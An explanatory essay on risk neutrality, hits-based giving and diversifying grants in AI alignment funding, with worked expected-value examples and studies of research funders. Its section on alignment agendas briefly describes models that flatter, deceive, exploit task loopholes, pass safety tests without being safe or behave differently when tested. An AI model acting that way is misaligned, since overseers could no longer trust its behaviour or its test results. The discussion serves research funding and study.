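# Risk neutrality and hits-based giving in the funding of AI alignment research

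## What it means for a research funder to be risk-neutral

Research funders have to choose among projects before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. A risk-neutral funder estimates how much good each project would do if it succeeded and how likely it is to succeed, then funds whatever does the most good on average, without minding whether the good arrives steadily or in rare large lumps. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. Surprisingly, it seems to follow that a risk-neutral funder has no reason to avoid grants that will probably fail, or to spread her money over several projects merely to make her results steadier. Both conclusions apply especially strongly to funders of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because the projects are speculative and the disaster they are meant to prevent could be very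 large.

### Expected value and variance

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two applications on her desk. One team would run a familiar safety test on newer AI models, and this will certainly do 10 units of good. The other team wants to try a new method that has one chance in ten of working. If it works it will do 120 units of good, and otherwise none. (The numbers are inventions, and a unit can stand for whatever the funder cares about, such as a year of healthy life.)

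The expected value of a grant is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the new method that is 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 0 = 12 units, against 10 for the familiar test. Variance measures how widely the outcomes spread around the expected value. It is the probability-weighted average of their squared distances from it, which for the new method is 0.1 × (120 − 12)² + 0.9 × (0 − 12)² = 1,296. The square root of the variance, 36 units, gives a typical distance from the expected value. The familiar test has a variance of zero.

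A risk-neutral funder ranks options by expected value alone. She therefore funds the new method, even though it has a 90% chance of producing nothing. Hits-based giving is the practice of deliberately funding such long shots, in the belief that a few very large successes produce most of the good. If success were worth only 100 units, both grants would have an expected value of 10 and she would be indifferent between them. Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, defines risk neutrality by this indifference. A risk-averse funder would choose the certain 10 units in that case, and might still choose them when success is worth 120.

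The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. If success were worth 90 units, the new method would have an expected value of 9 and would lose, even though a breakthrough would still be by far the best outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Two sets of numbers can both rank a dry walk with free hands highest and a soaking lowest, yet make different choices best. So a funder who believes that a breakthrough would be better than a modest result must also judge how many times better.

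### Three attitudes that share a name

People use "risk aversion" for at least three attitudes, and a funder can have any one of them without the others.

The most familiar reason for avoiding risk is that money has diminishing value. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli considered a lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, and Bernoulli thought a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 for it but a pauper could not, because each further coin matters less to a person the more he has. If, for illustration, the value of a fortune is its square root, then to a pauper whose whole wealth is 9,000 ducats, keeping it is worth about 95, and swapping it for the ticket is worth half of 141, or about 71. To a man with a million ducats, keeping his money is worth 1,000, and buying the ticket is worth very slightly more.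 The two men can choose differently without any special feeling about risk, because each is averaging what the money is worth to him, which economists call its utility.

Aversion to spread in the good itself is different from valuing each additional unit less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility theory, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but cannot tolerate more than a cup. The other enjoys every cup as much as the last, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for a very large prize. Both prefer one certain cup to a coin-flip between none and two. The first does so because a second cup is worthless to her, and the second because he dislikes the gamble, even though it would give him just as much enjoyment on average. Effective Altruism Concepts calls only the second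 drinker's attitude "pure" risk aversion. Expected utility theory, the prevailing account of rational choice, does not permit it, though the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended it as rational.

Finally, ambiguity aversion is a dislike of options whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suppose a third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single estimate of the number of black balls is consistent with both choices, because the first implies that fewer than a third of the balls are black and the second implies that more than a third are. These people seem to prefer known odds. A bet on a fair coin has a wide spread of outcomes but no ambiguity, so a person might accept it and refuse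 to bet on the urn.

A funder with pure risk aversion might refuse the grant for the new method even if she fully trusted the one-in-ten estimate, because nine times in ten the money achieves nothing. An ambiguity-averse funder might refuse it because she doesn't trust the estimate and suspects that the true chance could as easily be one in a hundred. The diminishing value of money to a person gives neither of them a reason to refuse, since a funder is no poorer if the project fails than if it succeeds.

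### Why investors diversify

Diversification means splitting money among several options instead of giving it all to the one that looks best. The case for it is strong for someone investing her own savings, because each extra dollar is worth less to her as she gets richer. Suppose an investor has $100,000 and can put it into either or both of two young companies. Each has an even chance of tripling her stake and an even chance of wiping it out, and the two outcomes are independent. The last column uses the square-root rule again, with wealth in thousands of dollars.

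| What she does | Possible final wealth | Average wealth | Average worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cash | $100,000 for certain | $100,000 | 10.0 |
| Buys one company | $300,000 or nothing, with even chances | $150,000 | 8.7 |
| Buys half of each | $300,000 (1 in 4), $150,000 (1 in 2), nothing (1 in 4) | $150,000 | 10.5 |

Splitting the money doesn't raise her average wealth, but it makes the investment worth having, whereas putting everything into one company was worse than keeping the cash. If she has $150,000, gaining another $150,000 would add about 5 to her total, and losing $150,000 would subtract about 12. Because a loss hurts her more than an equal gain helps, she benefits when a middling result replaces some of the extreme ones.

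If the stakes are people cured of a disease instead of dollars in a private account, the three-hundredth patient gains as much from the cure as the first did. Value then rises in proportion to the number of people cured, so the last column of the table would repeat the one before it, and the two ways of investing would tie. Effective Altruism Concepts concludes that altruists should be close to risk-neutral about money, because the returns to altruistic effort may diminish, but much more slowly than the value of money to one person. The economist Steven Landsburg took the point further in 1997. According to the EA Forum Wiki's *Philanthropic diversification*, he argued that a donor who believes her first dollar will do the most good at a certain charity should give the rest of her dollars there too.

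That argument concerns attitudes to risk, but a funder can have other reasons to split her money. If she gives a great deal to a small organisation, her later dollars will do less good than her earlier ones did, and at some point another organisation becomes the better choice. Marginal value, the expected good done by the next dollar, can therefore fall even if she is perfectly risk-neutral about the good done. This matters in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving and its main backer supply a large share of the philanthropic money, as Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

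The other caution is that many people do not behave as the argument recommends. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) reports anecdotally that people who believe they are doing the most good often prefer to split their donations even when this lowers the expected value, and that they explain this preference by risk aversion. The investor's reason for caution does not apply to them, so if they have a good reason, it must be a different one.

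### Alignment research and its agendas

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The difficulty comes from the way developers build these systems. They do not write out the behaviour of a modern AI model line by line. They set an objective and adjust a very large network until it scores well. The objective may fail to capture what they wanted. Or it may capture it well enough in training, while many different learned behaviours would satisfy it equally, and the network may settle on one that goes wrong in new conditions. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), the research agenda of a philanthropic science funder, gives the example of a model that learns to win users' approval in place of being helpful, or to pass safety tests in place of being safe. Some failures of this family already occur in deployed products,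 among them flattery, deception and the exploiting of loopholes in a task. The graver worry, set out in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), is that far more capable systems might pursue goals that nobody gave them, and be well placed to achieve them. (Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.)

Alignment research is divided into agendas, lines of work whose projects share assumptions and methods. Open Philanthropy's call named 21 research areas in five clusters. One of them, control evaluations, tests whether safeguards would hold if a model were working against its overseers. Interpretability researchers assume that people can learn to read a network's internal workings, and look for the concepts it represents there. A more theoretical group studies why training favours one solution over others that fit the data equally well. Schmidt Sciences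 also wants work on amplified oversight, in which a weaker supervisor checks a stronger system, for instance by having models debate each other or by breaking a task into parts that a person can verify.

The value of each of these agendas depends on different facts. If networks turn out not to contain readable concepts, many interpretability projects will lose their value together, while control evaluations, which can be done without examining the model's internals, may lose very little. Ten grants within one agenda are therefore more likely to fail together than ten grants spread across several.

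### Why alignment grants are hard to judge

Open Philanthropy observed that fundamental research in any field often takes many years or even decades to produce usable techniques. Its own grants for single projects typically ran for six months to two years, and Schmidt Sciences (2026) invited projects lasting one to three years in its latest call. Funders therefore have to decide whether to renew a grant long before they can know whether the idea behind it was right.

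Success is also hard to recognise. A model can look aligned in training and fail under pressure or in unfamiliar situations, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. A method that passes every available check may therefore have changed only the model's surface behaviour. Methods that work on current systems may also stop working later. Open Philanthropy expects many current techniques to break down once an AI can outsmart the people supervising it. Schmidt Sciences says weak proposals often fail to state what anyone would learn if the project did not work. Requiring this is sensible because it gives the funder something to assess when the grant ends, but it doesn't show whether the agenda as a whole was worth backing.

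Experts disagree about which research bets were good, even in hindsight. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Dan Braun (2026) thanked people who had pursued ambitious directions that came to nothing, writing "thank you for your +EV" (positive expected value). This praise is risk-neutral because it depends on the quality of the bet and not on the result. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the research group Redwood Research, replied that he would want to know which bets had looked good beforehand. He counted the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) among them, but thought that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks in detail, had probably been bad for the field because it kept people from other work. If people who know the field from the inside cannot agree on which past bets were good, a grantmaker's estimates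 for new ones deserve wide margins of error.

The last difficulty is that alignment research partly aims to prevent an event that may never happen. A vaccine trial can compare people who received the vaccine with people who did not, but there is only one world to observe. If very capable AI arrives without a catastrophe, nobody will know for certain whether alignment research prevented one or whether none was going to happen anyway. Open Philanthropy itself calls the reasons for expecting dangerous goals plausible but not conclusive. In an interview with the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, Hilary Greaves described the chance that one person's contribution tips the balance on human extinction as "minuscule". Funders rely instead on more immediate signs, such as whether others adopt the research. Coefficient Giving points out that Redwood Research's work on control, which it supported,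 has spread to the UK's AI Security Institute. That is good evidence that other experts find the work useful, but much weaker evidence of how much it has reduced the danger.

An alignment funder therefore has to estimate the "one chance in ten" of the opening example herself, without a record of past trials like the one an insurer can use to look up how often houses burn down. She may never see outcomes that would correct her estimate.

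Funders in this position do spread their money. *The Alignment Project*, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute runs with other governments, companies and philanthropists, divided its first round among more than 60 projects. Which reasons for doing so would still hold if the funders were strictly risk-neutral, and so had no interest in steadier results for their own sake? And should they be risk-neutral when the outcome in question may be a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover? Fear of such an outcome does not necessarily favour spreading, because a funder who gives extra weight to the worst case might instead put everything into the one agenda she thinks most likely to prevent it.

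## Hits-based giving: the case for funding work that will probably fail

A risk-neutral funder may back projects that will probably fail, but her risk neutrality gives her no reason to seek them out. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in April 2016 in the best-known defence of hits-based giving. He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Each would prevent 500 deaths on average, so he rated them equally promising.

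Most funders Karnofsky had met held firm views on whether to take big risks or stick to proven work. He thought his own organisation was unusual in having no such preference. It was willing to fund work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough, and just as willing to fund safe work. He leaned towards long shots because he suspected that philanthropy might be a "hits business", with successes big enough to make up for many failures. If he is wrong and the best opportunities are mostly safe, a risk-neutral funder should choose those.

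### Why the best grants might be long shots

Karnofsky's evidence was partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on farm yields in poor countries, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, an American heiress, was reportedly the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. American conservatives spent heavily on reshaping the legal profession and changed it profoundly, though they had no way of predicting whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether the effects were good.

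Few historians write about the foundation whose crop research came to nothing, so nobody can tell from a list of famous successes how often such bets succeed. Karnofsky responded to this problem in a footnote, saying he had not searched a huge field. He thought all these donors would probably have appeared, before making their gifts, on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This helps only a little, because a reader would still need to know who else was on those lists and how often they failed.

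One very large success can make up for a long list of failed grants. In Karnofsky's example, $1 million prevents 500 deaths, or $2,000 per death. If the Rockefeller Foundation's Green Revolution programme saved a billion lives, it did as much good as $2 trillion spent at that price. Suppose the foundation deserves only a hundredth of the credit, since many others contributed and somebody might have done the research later anyway. Its share still matches $20 billion of spending. But this calculation leaves out how likely a funder is to find another success on that scale, and there may have been only a handful to find in the whole century.

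Karnofsky also argued that philanthropists usually have less money than governments or commercial investors, but much less need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. They can therefore support ideas that are new, slow to mature or hard to explain, and can let many of them fail.

The value of this freedom depends on whether other funders leave good long shots unfunded. If they don't, a philanthropist looking for neglected ones will find only bad ones. There is fairly good evidence that they do. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 grant cycles that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2015. They measured the riskiness of each in four ways, including whether its papers became either breakthroughs or complete failures and how far the scientist had moved from earlier work. On every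 measure, NIH renewed the riskiest tenth of grants less often than the safest tenth, by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 9.5% to 24.4% of the renewal rate.

Franzoni and Veugelers (2025), in *Funding Breakthrough Research. An Update and Research Agenda*, reviewed similar studies and found that funders in several countries put novel work at a disadvantage. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private Danish funder, individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But after panels discussed the proposals, a novel one was 7 to 9% less likely to be funded than a conventional one with the same average score.

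Some of this caution may be sensible. Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that society may gain from a higher bar for risky projects, because it screens out failures that lead nowhere. They suspect that NIH set the bar too high, partly because the riskier grants it did renew led to papers that patents cited more often. That finding supports their suspicion only indirectly, since it reflects the average quality of the risky grants that were renewed, not the quality of those that narrowly missed renewal.

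Finally, Karnofsky compared philanthropy with venture capital, in which investors buy shares in many young companies and expect a few to pay for all the rest. The comparison is useful up to a point. In financial markets, risky investments tend to pay more on average because investors dislike risk and will take it on only at a low price. Research has no such market, and Azoulay and Greenblatt point out that the trade-off between risk and reward is less obvious in research. The Human Genome Project, for example, was both very likely to succeed and very valuable. So a funder can't assume that a risky project would do a great deal of good if it worked, and has to look for evidence of that project by project. Venture investors also find out what their companies were worth when somebody buys them, whereas an alignment funder may never find out what her grants were worth.

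### Rules for choosing among long shots

Karnofsky tested the usual rules of good grantmaking by asking whether each would have ruled out the biggest successes imaginable. He thought that requiring strong evidence would, because evidence is slow and expensive to gather, and others have already funded most of the ideas that have it. Requiring a high probability of success would too, since a funder can rarely be confident of a large effect without strong evidence. Deferring to experts would rule out any project meant to change expert opinion. Karnofsky would have worried if no expert agreed with him, but where experts disagreed he was willing to side with some of them.

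He went further than many funders would. He did not expect his staff to be able to justify every grant in writing, and he refused to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and he thought a rule against taking advice from friends would deprive him of some of the advice he valued most. Staff still had to disclose such ties and seek out opposing views.

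He proposed that, instead of following the usual rules, a funder should consider the good a project would do if it achieved all its long-term goals (the best plausible case) and the damage it would do if it were misguided (the worst plausible case). The best case indicates how important the project is, and the worst indicates how much checking it needs, though grants that could do serious harm also raise other problems. The funder also needs deep knowledge of the field, or a trusted adviser who has it. Funders who understand a field only superficially tend to duplicate other people's grants or fund projects that others rejected for good reasons.

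Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision. He thought a compromise among many people was usually defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. He hoped eventually to leave most choices in each cause to the person who knew it best. He also preferred funding a strong leader, with few conditions, to paying unremarkable people to carry out his own plans.

Coefficient Giving's current position is more guarded. Its *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the comparison of the two grants but adds that the funder's estimates are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to favour safer grants. If staff put the long shot's chance at 10% when it is really 5%, the grant prevents 250 deaths on average, half as many as the safe one. A risk-neutral funder should also correct for this optimism, because it inflates the expected value. Correcting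 an overestimate of five percentage points barely changes the expected value of a project estimated to have a 90% chance of success, but it halves that of a project estimated to have a 10% chance.

Coefficient Giving has also tightened its demands on applicants, and its staff do not fund a project if they aren't sure what success would look like. This test is harder for alignment research to meet than for a campaign to change a law, which clearly succeeds if the law changes.

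### What research funders have found

The best-known test of failure-tolerant funding compares two ways of funding American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, chooses scientists instead of projects and lets them change direction. It supports them for many years, and if it drops them, it pays for two more years while they find other funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) uses its standard grant to support a specific research plan, and is less forgiving at renewal. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares 73 scientists from HHMI's 1993 to 1995 intakes with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prizes early in their careers, after adjusting the NIH group to make it more like the HHMI group.

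After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more flops, defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment. The keywords of their papers became more novel too. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that HHMI's support had led the scientists to take bigger risks.

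The HHMI scientists had more hits and more flops, as hits-based giving would predict. But their flops grew no faster than their total number of papers, so a much larger share of their papers were hits, while the share that were flops apparently did not rise. That would also happen if HHMI had chosen better scientists.

HHMI had certainly chosen strong scientists. According to a critique of the study on the blog Nintil, they had already published, on average, 2.3 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group before their appointment, and by the end of their careers the ratio was 2.65. The statistical adjustment is meant to remove this head start, but it works only if the study's data include everything that HHMI's judges noticed about the candidates, whom they interviewed in person. Nintil suspects that the 96% figure is too high. Azoulay and colleagues themselves warned that they could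 not separate the effect of tolerating failure from other differences between the funders, such as longer grants and the way each chose its scientists.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that patient, forgiving support helps excellent scientists do exceptional work. It is weaker evidence for funding unproven people, such as a newcomer with an odd idea who is seeking a first alignment grant, because HHMI looked for candidates who had already made a major discovery.

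The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) takes that sort of bet more openly. Since 2019, its 1000 Ideas programme has given speculative projects €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Reviewers do not know who the applicants are, and a lottery decides among proposals that pass a quality threshold. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared the programme with the fund's ordinary project grants. Citation results varied more among the scientists 1000 Ideas supported, with a standard deviation of 3.01 against 2.45. Vingre and colleagues attribute the extra spread to the programme, because the rejected applicants to the two schemes did not differ significantly. But the rejected 1000 Ideas applicants had a standard deviation of 2.97, almost the same as the successful ones, so much of the spread may come from the kind of scientist who applies.

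About a fifth of the grantees who answered a survey said that their original approach had failed. (Vingre's later summary, *Funding high-risk research*, puts the figure at about a quarter.) This is far below Karnofsky's 90%, even though four in five had agreed that their idea carried a significant chance of failure. The two figures measure slightly different kinds of failure, since a project can go to plan and still change nothing. Vingre and colleagues found that few of the projects could yet be called groundbreaking, which is unsurprising for small and recent grants.

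A wider spread of results is only worth having if the average is at least as good. Franzoni and Veugelers report mixed findings on whether this holds for novel research. Papers that cite combinations of journals nobody has combined before receive more citations on average, with a wider spread. But researchers who studied work on previously unexplored chemical relationships found that it was more likely both to achieve high impact and to fail, and that on balance a scientist could expect more from a safer path. Another team found that the impact of scientists' work falls steeply the further they move from what they did before.

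Those studies count citations, which reward the scientist. A discovery can be worth far more to the world than to the person who made it, so an altruistic funder may do better to back riskier work even when a safe path is better for the scientist's career. Still, nothing in this research supports the idea that risky work does more good on average simply because it is risky.

### Whether anyone can pick the hits

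Hits-based giving depends heavily on the funder's judgment. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (2016) worried that poor selection would turn it into "random giving". Even if a field contains a few superb projects, a funder who cannot find them should expect the field's average result, which may be worse than that of a charity with proven results.

A funder needs some skill at picking projects for hits-based giving to beat a safe grant, but that skill can be modest. As an invented example, suppose that one project in a hundred does 5,000 units of good and the rest do none, while a safe grant does 200. Picking at random yields 50 units on average, a quarter of what the safe grant does. If the funder can raise her odds of picking a success from one in a hundred to one in twenty, she averages 250 units and beats the safe grant, even though she is still wrong 19 times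 in 20.

Reviewers of research proposals don't show much ability to predict which ones will produce hits. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an analysis of 6,873 grants for heart, lung and blood research over thirty years. When one grant led to a paper in the top tenth by citations and another did not, the first had the better review score 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. However, the analysis covers only funded proposals, and reviewers may be much better at weeding out hopeless proposals than at ranking good ones.

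Karnofsky distrusted committees and wanted to rely on one well-informed person who was excited about an idea that few others appreciated. Some funders have begun to apply this approach through a "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Wang tested the thinking behind it on 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, rejected between 2017 and 2024. He used later citations to judge which of them the conference should have accepted if it had had room for 10% more papers. Choosing papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer worked about as well as a lottery. Choosing those with the highest average score did 7.75 points better on a scale where 100 marks the most-cited papers.

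This counts against the idea that a lone enthusiast usually sees something the group has missed. It is less damaging to Karnofsky's version, in which the enthusiast has spent years learning a field and its people. Wang's measure is also poorly suited to hits, because a paper that founds a new field scores hardly higher on a percentile scale than one in the top 1%, and hits-based funders care most about that difference. The US energy research agency ARPA-E is closer to Karnofsky's model, because its programme directors choose projects without a panel. According to research that Wang cites, they favour proposals that divide reviewers, and their projects have not done significantly worse in the short term. That research has not shown that they find more breakthroughs.

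A rougher comparison suggests that large funders have little skill at picking research topics before they grow. In *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, Gracia (2026) listed the twenty topics that appeared in the most grants from each of eight European and American research funders. He counted a topic as a success if the number of papers on it tripled within three years and reached at least 100 a year. Depending on the funder, between 20.8% and 35.8% of the topics succeeded, compared with 22.3% of topics drawn at random from a pool of candidates. The method may undercount the funders' successes because it relies on exact matches between names. Gracia's company was also testing its own prediction software against the funders. A funder's most common topics are also not necessarily its boldest bets.

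### Telling a sound policy from a run of bad picks

A funder who expects most of her grants to fail can explain away almost any record. Suppose her policy is worthwhile if one grant in ten is a hit and wasteful if only one in twenty is. After 20 grants, a funder with the good policy will have one hit or none 39% of the time, while a funder with the bad policy will have two or more 26% of the time. Even after 100 grants, an auditor who approves any funder with at least eight hits will wrongly reject a good one about one time in five and wrongly approve a bad one about one time in eight. This assumes that all hits are equally valuable and that everyone can recognise them, neither of which is true in alignment research.

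Karnofsky admitted that outsiders would often see his best grants as poor decisions based on speculation and an insular circle of friends. A funder who really was making poor decisions would look the same to them. He answered that people could judge how a funder behaves before the results are in. An arrogant funder is certain of being right, jumps to conclusions and may think that the cause excuses deception. A good hits-based funder admits doubt, studies the case against her own ideas and keeps to ordinary standards of honesty. Others can observe these differences, but a funder can have all the good qualities and still be bad at picking hits.

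Karnofsky accepted that his published explanations would not always convince people who didn't already trust him. He was writing mainly for major donors, who could take the time to investigate for themselves. Public funders cannot ask for trust in the same way. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that the officials who award public grants answer to politicians, and may feel pressure to show steady success rather than a string of failures and an occasional triumph. The Austrian fund FWF plans, according to its *1000 Ideas Evaluation* statement, to ask grantees about obstacles and negative or unexpected findings as well as the usual outputs. The answers would help outsiders tell which failures taught people something.

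A direct measurement would be better, and Wildeford tried to arrange one. He proposed adding up the good done by the largest successes of the ten biggest foundations of 1975 to 2000, then dividing it by everything those foundations had spent. He would have considered hits-based giving vindicated if the result was even about as good as giving cash to poor people. A later version would have drawn 40 grants from funders who took big risks and funders who preferred proven work, then had judges rank them without knowing who had funded each one. He offered $1,500, later $2,000, to whoever did the work. In August 2017 he reported that the project was not feasible, because most foundations had no public digital grant records and the rest mostly began theirs after 2000.

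Coefficient Giving now asks its staff to forecast each grant's odds of success and to track how the forecasts turn out. This is useful because it lets the organization check whether grants that staff thought 10% likely to succeed did so about 10% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether the successes were as valuable as staff had hoped.

The funder also names some of its hits in *Hits-Based Giving*, including early support for David Baker's protein design laboratory, whose work helped him win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and campaigns that won cage-free commitments from over 2,700 companies. Its disappointments include genetic methods of controlling malaria, which have advanced but not yet saved lives, and lobbying for pandemic preparedness, which secured little of the funding it sought. The page gives no overall hit rate, and none of the hits or disappointments it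 names is a grant for alignment research, so it shows that the approach has worked in several other fields but not how often it works in alignment.

An alignment funder could start to test how well she chooses projects by adapting a method that Gracia proposes for checking predictions about research. He fixes the list of bets, the pool of candidates and the definition of success before anyone can know the results, then compares the bets with a random draw from the same pool. For a round of grants, a funder might count a project as a hit if at least two AI developers were using its methods within three years, then compare her choices with the serious applications she had turned down. The comparison would not be entirely fair, since the rejected projects might not have found funding elsewhere, and developers' use of a method does not prove that it has made AI safer. Still, because she would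 have defined success in advance, the results could show that her choices did no better than the applications she rejected.

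## Why a risk-neutral funder gains nothing from lower variance

Once a funder has ranked her applications as well as she can, she still has to decide whether to give everything to the one at the top or share the money among several. Sharing usually makes her results steadier, and a private investor would accept a slightly lower average return in exchange for that. The argument that an altruistic funder should not do so has five premises:

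1. She cares how good the world is, not how much of the good is her own doing.
2. She ranks gambles by the expected goodness of the world.
3. The total good is the sum of what each project contributes separately.
4. Each further dollar in a project adds the same expected good as the one before.
5. Nothing she learns from one grant, and nothing other funders do, changes the value of the next.

If all five hold, she should give everything to the project with the highest expected value per dollar.

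### Landsburg's version

Steven Landsburg made a well-known early version of the argument in *Giving your all* (Slate, 1997). He imagined a donor who gives $100 to the aid charity CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. By choosing CARE first, she judged that her money would do more good there. Her $100 does not noticeably reduce the number of hungry children, so CARE can use the next $100 just as well. Giving it to the cancer society therefore means "admitting that you were wrong to give $100 to CARE today".

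Landsburg's argument against splitting donations requires that the gifts be small compared with the charities and that the donor care only about the recipients. To test the second condition, he asked whether a donor who splits her gifts between CARE and the cancer society would skip CARE and give only to the cancer society if she heard that a stranger was about to give CARE $100. He bet that she would not. But CARE ends up $100 richer whoever gives the money, so if the stranger's gift doesn't make the cancer society the better choice, her own gift doesn't either. He concluded that people who split their donations are giving partly for their own satisfaction.

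An experiment by the economist Clair Null suggests that he was right about most of them. Null asked 200 donors to divide a gift between a charity they already supported and a set of international development charities with similar missions. Matching funds made a dollar go further at some charities than at others. Most donors still gave to several development charities, and donors gave up matching funds worth 25% of the value of their gifts. Null attributes about two-thirds of the splitting to "warm glow", the pleasure of giving itself. The remaining splitters seem to have disliked risk in the good their gifts would do, a motive that is harder to dismiss as vanity.

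### Two charities and $200

Lara Buchak defends risk aversion, but an example in her paper *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) shows why a risk-neutral donor gains nothing by splitting a donation between charities. A donor has $200 and can give to two charities, A and B. Every $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's approach works and 1 if it doesn't, and the donor doesn't know whether it works.

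Suppose each approach has an independent 50% chance of working. If the donor gives everything to A, she is equally likely to do 2 or 4 units of good. The average is 3, and the variance is 1 because both outcomes are one unit from the average. If she gives $100 to each charity, she does 2 units a quarter of the time, 3 units half the time and 4 units a quarter of the time. The average is still 3, but the variance falls to 0.5. A risk-neutral donor is indifferent between the two plans because their averages are equal.

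Now suppose that A's chance is 60% and B's is still 50%.

| How she gives the $200 | Average good, chances of 50% and 50% | Variance | Average good, chances of 60% and 50% | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to A | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| $100 to each | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.49 |
| All to B | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The split is still much steadier than either charity alone, but it now produces 0.1 fewer units of expected good than giving everything to A. If A's approach works with probability p and B's with probability q, giving everything to A produces 2 + 2p units on average, giving everything to B produces 2 + 2q, and splitting evenly produces 2 + p + q. The even split is always halfway between the other two, so it can tie with the better charity but never beat it. Uneven splits can't beat it either, because each $50 that the donor moves from A to B loses 0.05 units, whether it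 is the first $50 or the last.

The formula for the split does not depend on whether A and B tend to succeed together. If they always succeed or fail together, splitting doesn't reduce the variance at all. If B succeeds exactly when A fails, splitting guarantees 3 units. When each has an even chance of success, the average is 3 units in both cases, so a risk-neutral donor would not pay for the guarantee. A funder who accepted the five premises would likewise not object to putting all her money into a single alignment agenda whose projects are likely to fail together.

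Somebody might prefer a gamble with less variance for the sake of the people it affects, with no thought of her own record. A writer on the blog The Ethical Economist was therefore too quick to describe this kind of splitting as "putting your own satisfaction ahead of the expected good of the world". Such a person rejects the second premise, and pointing out that splitting lowers the average would not change her mind, because she already knows that.

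### Why the conclusion follows

The same reasoning works for any number of projects. Suppose that project 1 does g₁ units of expected good per dollar, project 2 does g₂, and so on, and that the funder gives them x₁, x₂ and so on out of a budget of M dollars. The expected good she adds is

g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + g₃x₃ + …

The funder can add the terms because the projects contribute separately. Each term is a project's grant multiplied by its g, because every dollar in a project does the same expected good. The values of g stay fixed because neither her earlier grants nor other funders change them. If g₁ is the largest, the sum is at most g₁M, which she reaches by giving project 1 her whole budget, M. Each dollar she gives project 2 instead lowers the sum by g₁ − g₂. If g₁ and g₂ are equal, she can divide the money between the two projects however she likes.

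Events in the rest of the world don't affect how a risk-neutral funder ranks projects, because their average value is the same whichever project she funds. Buchak points out that expected value theory lets a funder ignore these events, while theories that permit risk aversion do not.

The first premise therefore matters less than it seems to. A funder who cared only about her own contribution, and ranked options by its expected size, would choose the same project as one who cared about the whole world. Caring about her own contribution would lead her to split her funding only if she also disliked variance in that contribution or enjoyed supporting several causes.

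Small donors don't have to assume that returns are constant. *The one charity theorem*, an informal online proof, relies on the fact that any smooth curve, including a charity's returns, is almost straight over a short enough stretch. If a gift is small, its last dollar does almost as much good as its first, so the donor does best by choosing the charity where an extra dollar does the most good. *Counterfactual Giving*, a paper by the philosopher Patrick Wu, shows how small a typical gift is. Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, while the median salary of a philosophy professor was $79,930. Even a whole year's salary would change the income of a well-known organisation such as the Red Cross by less than a third of one per cent.

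Suppose that the good a $10 million charity does rises with the square root of its budget, so returns diminish quite fast. A gift of $200 lowers the value of the next dollar by about a thousandth of one per cent, and splitting the gift would help only if another charity's marginal value were within that distance of the first's. A foundation that gave the same charity $5 million would lower the value of the next dollar by 18%, so it can't assume that it should give everything to the charity that is best at the outset. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, finds that the most persuasive reasons for a risk-neutral giver to split apply to large grantmaking institutions and not to typical individual donors.

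Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* argues that if everyone followed this advice, donors would fund the best charity until it had no room for more, and later donors would move on to the next best. This works only if donors can see what others have given. A commenter on The Ethical Economist's post pointed out that people who choose charities by similar methods, without coordinating, could give a charity more than it can use.

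### What would have to change for spreading to win

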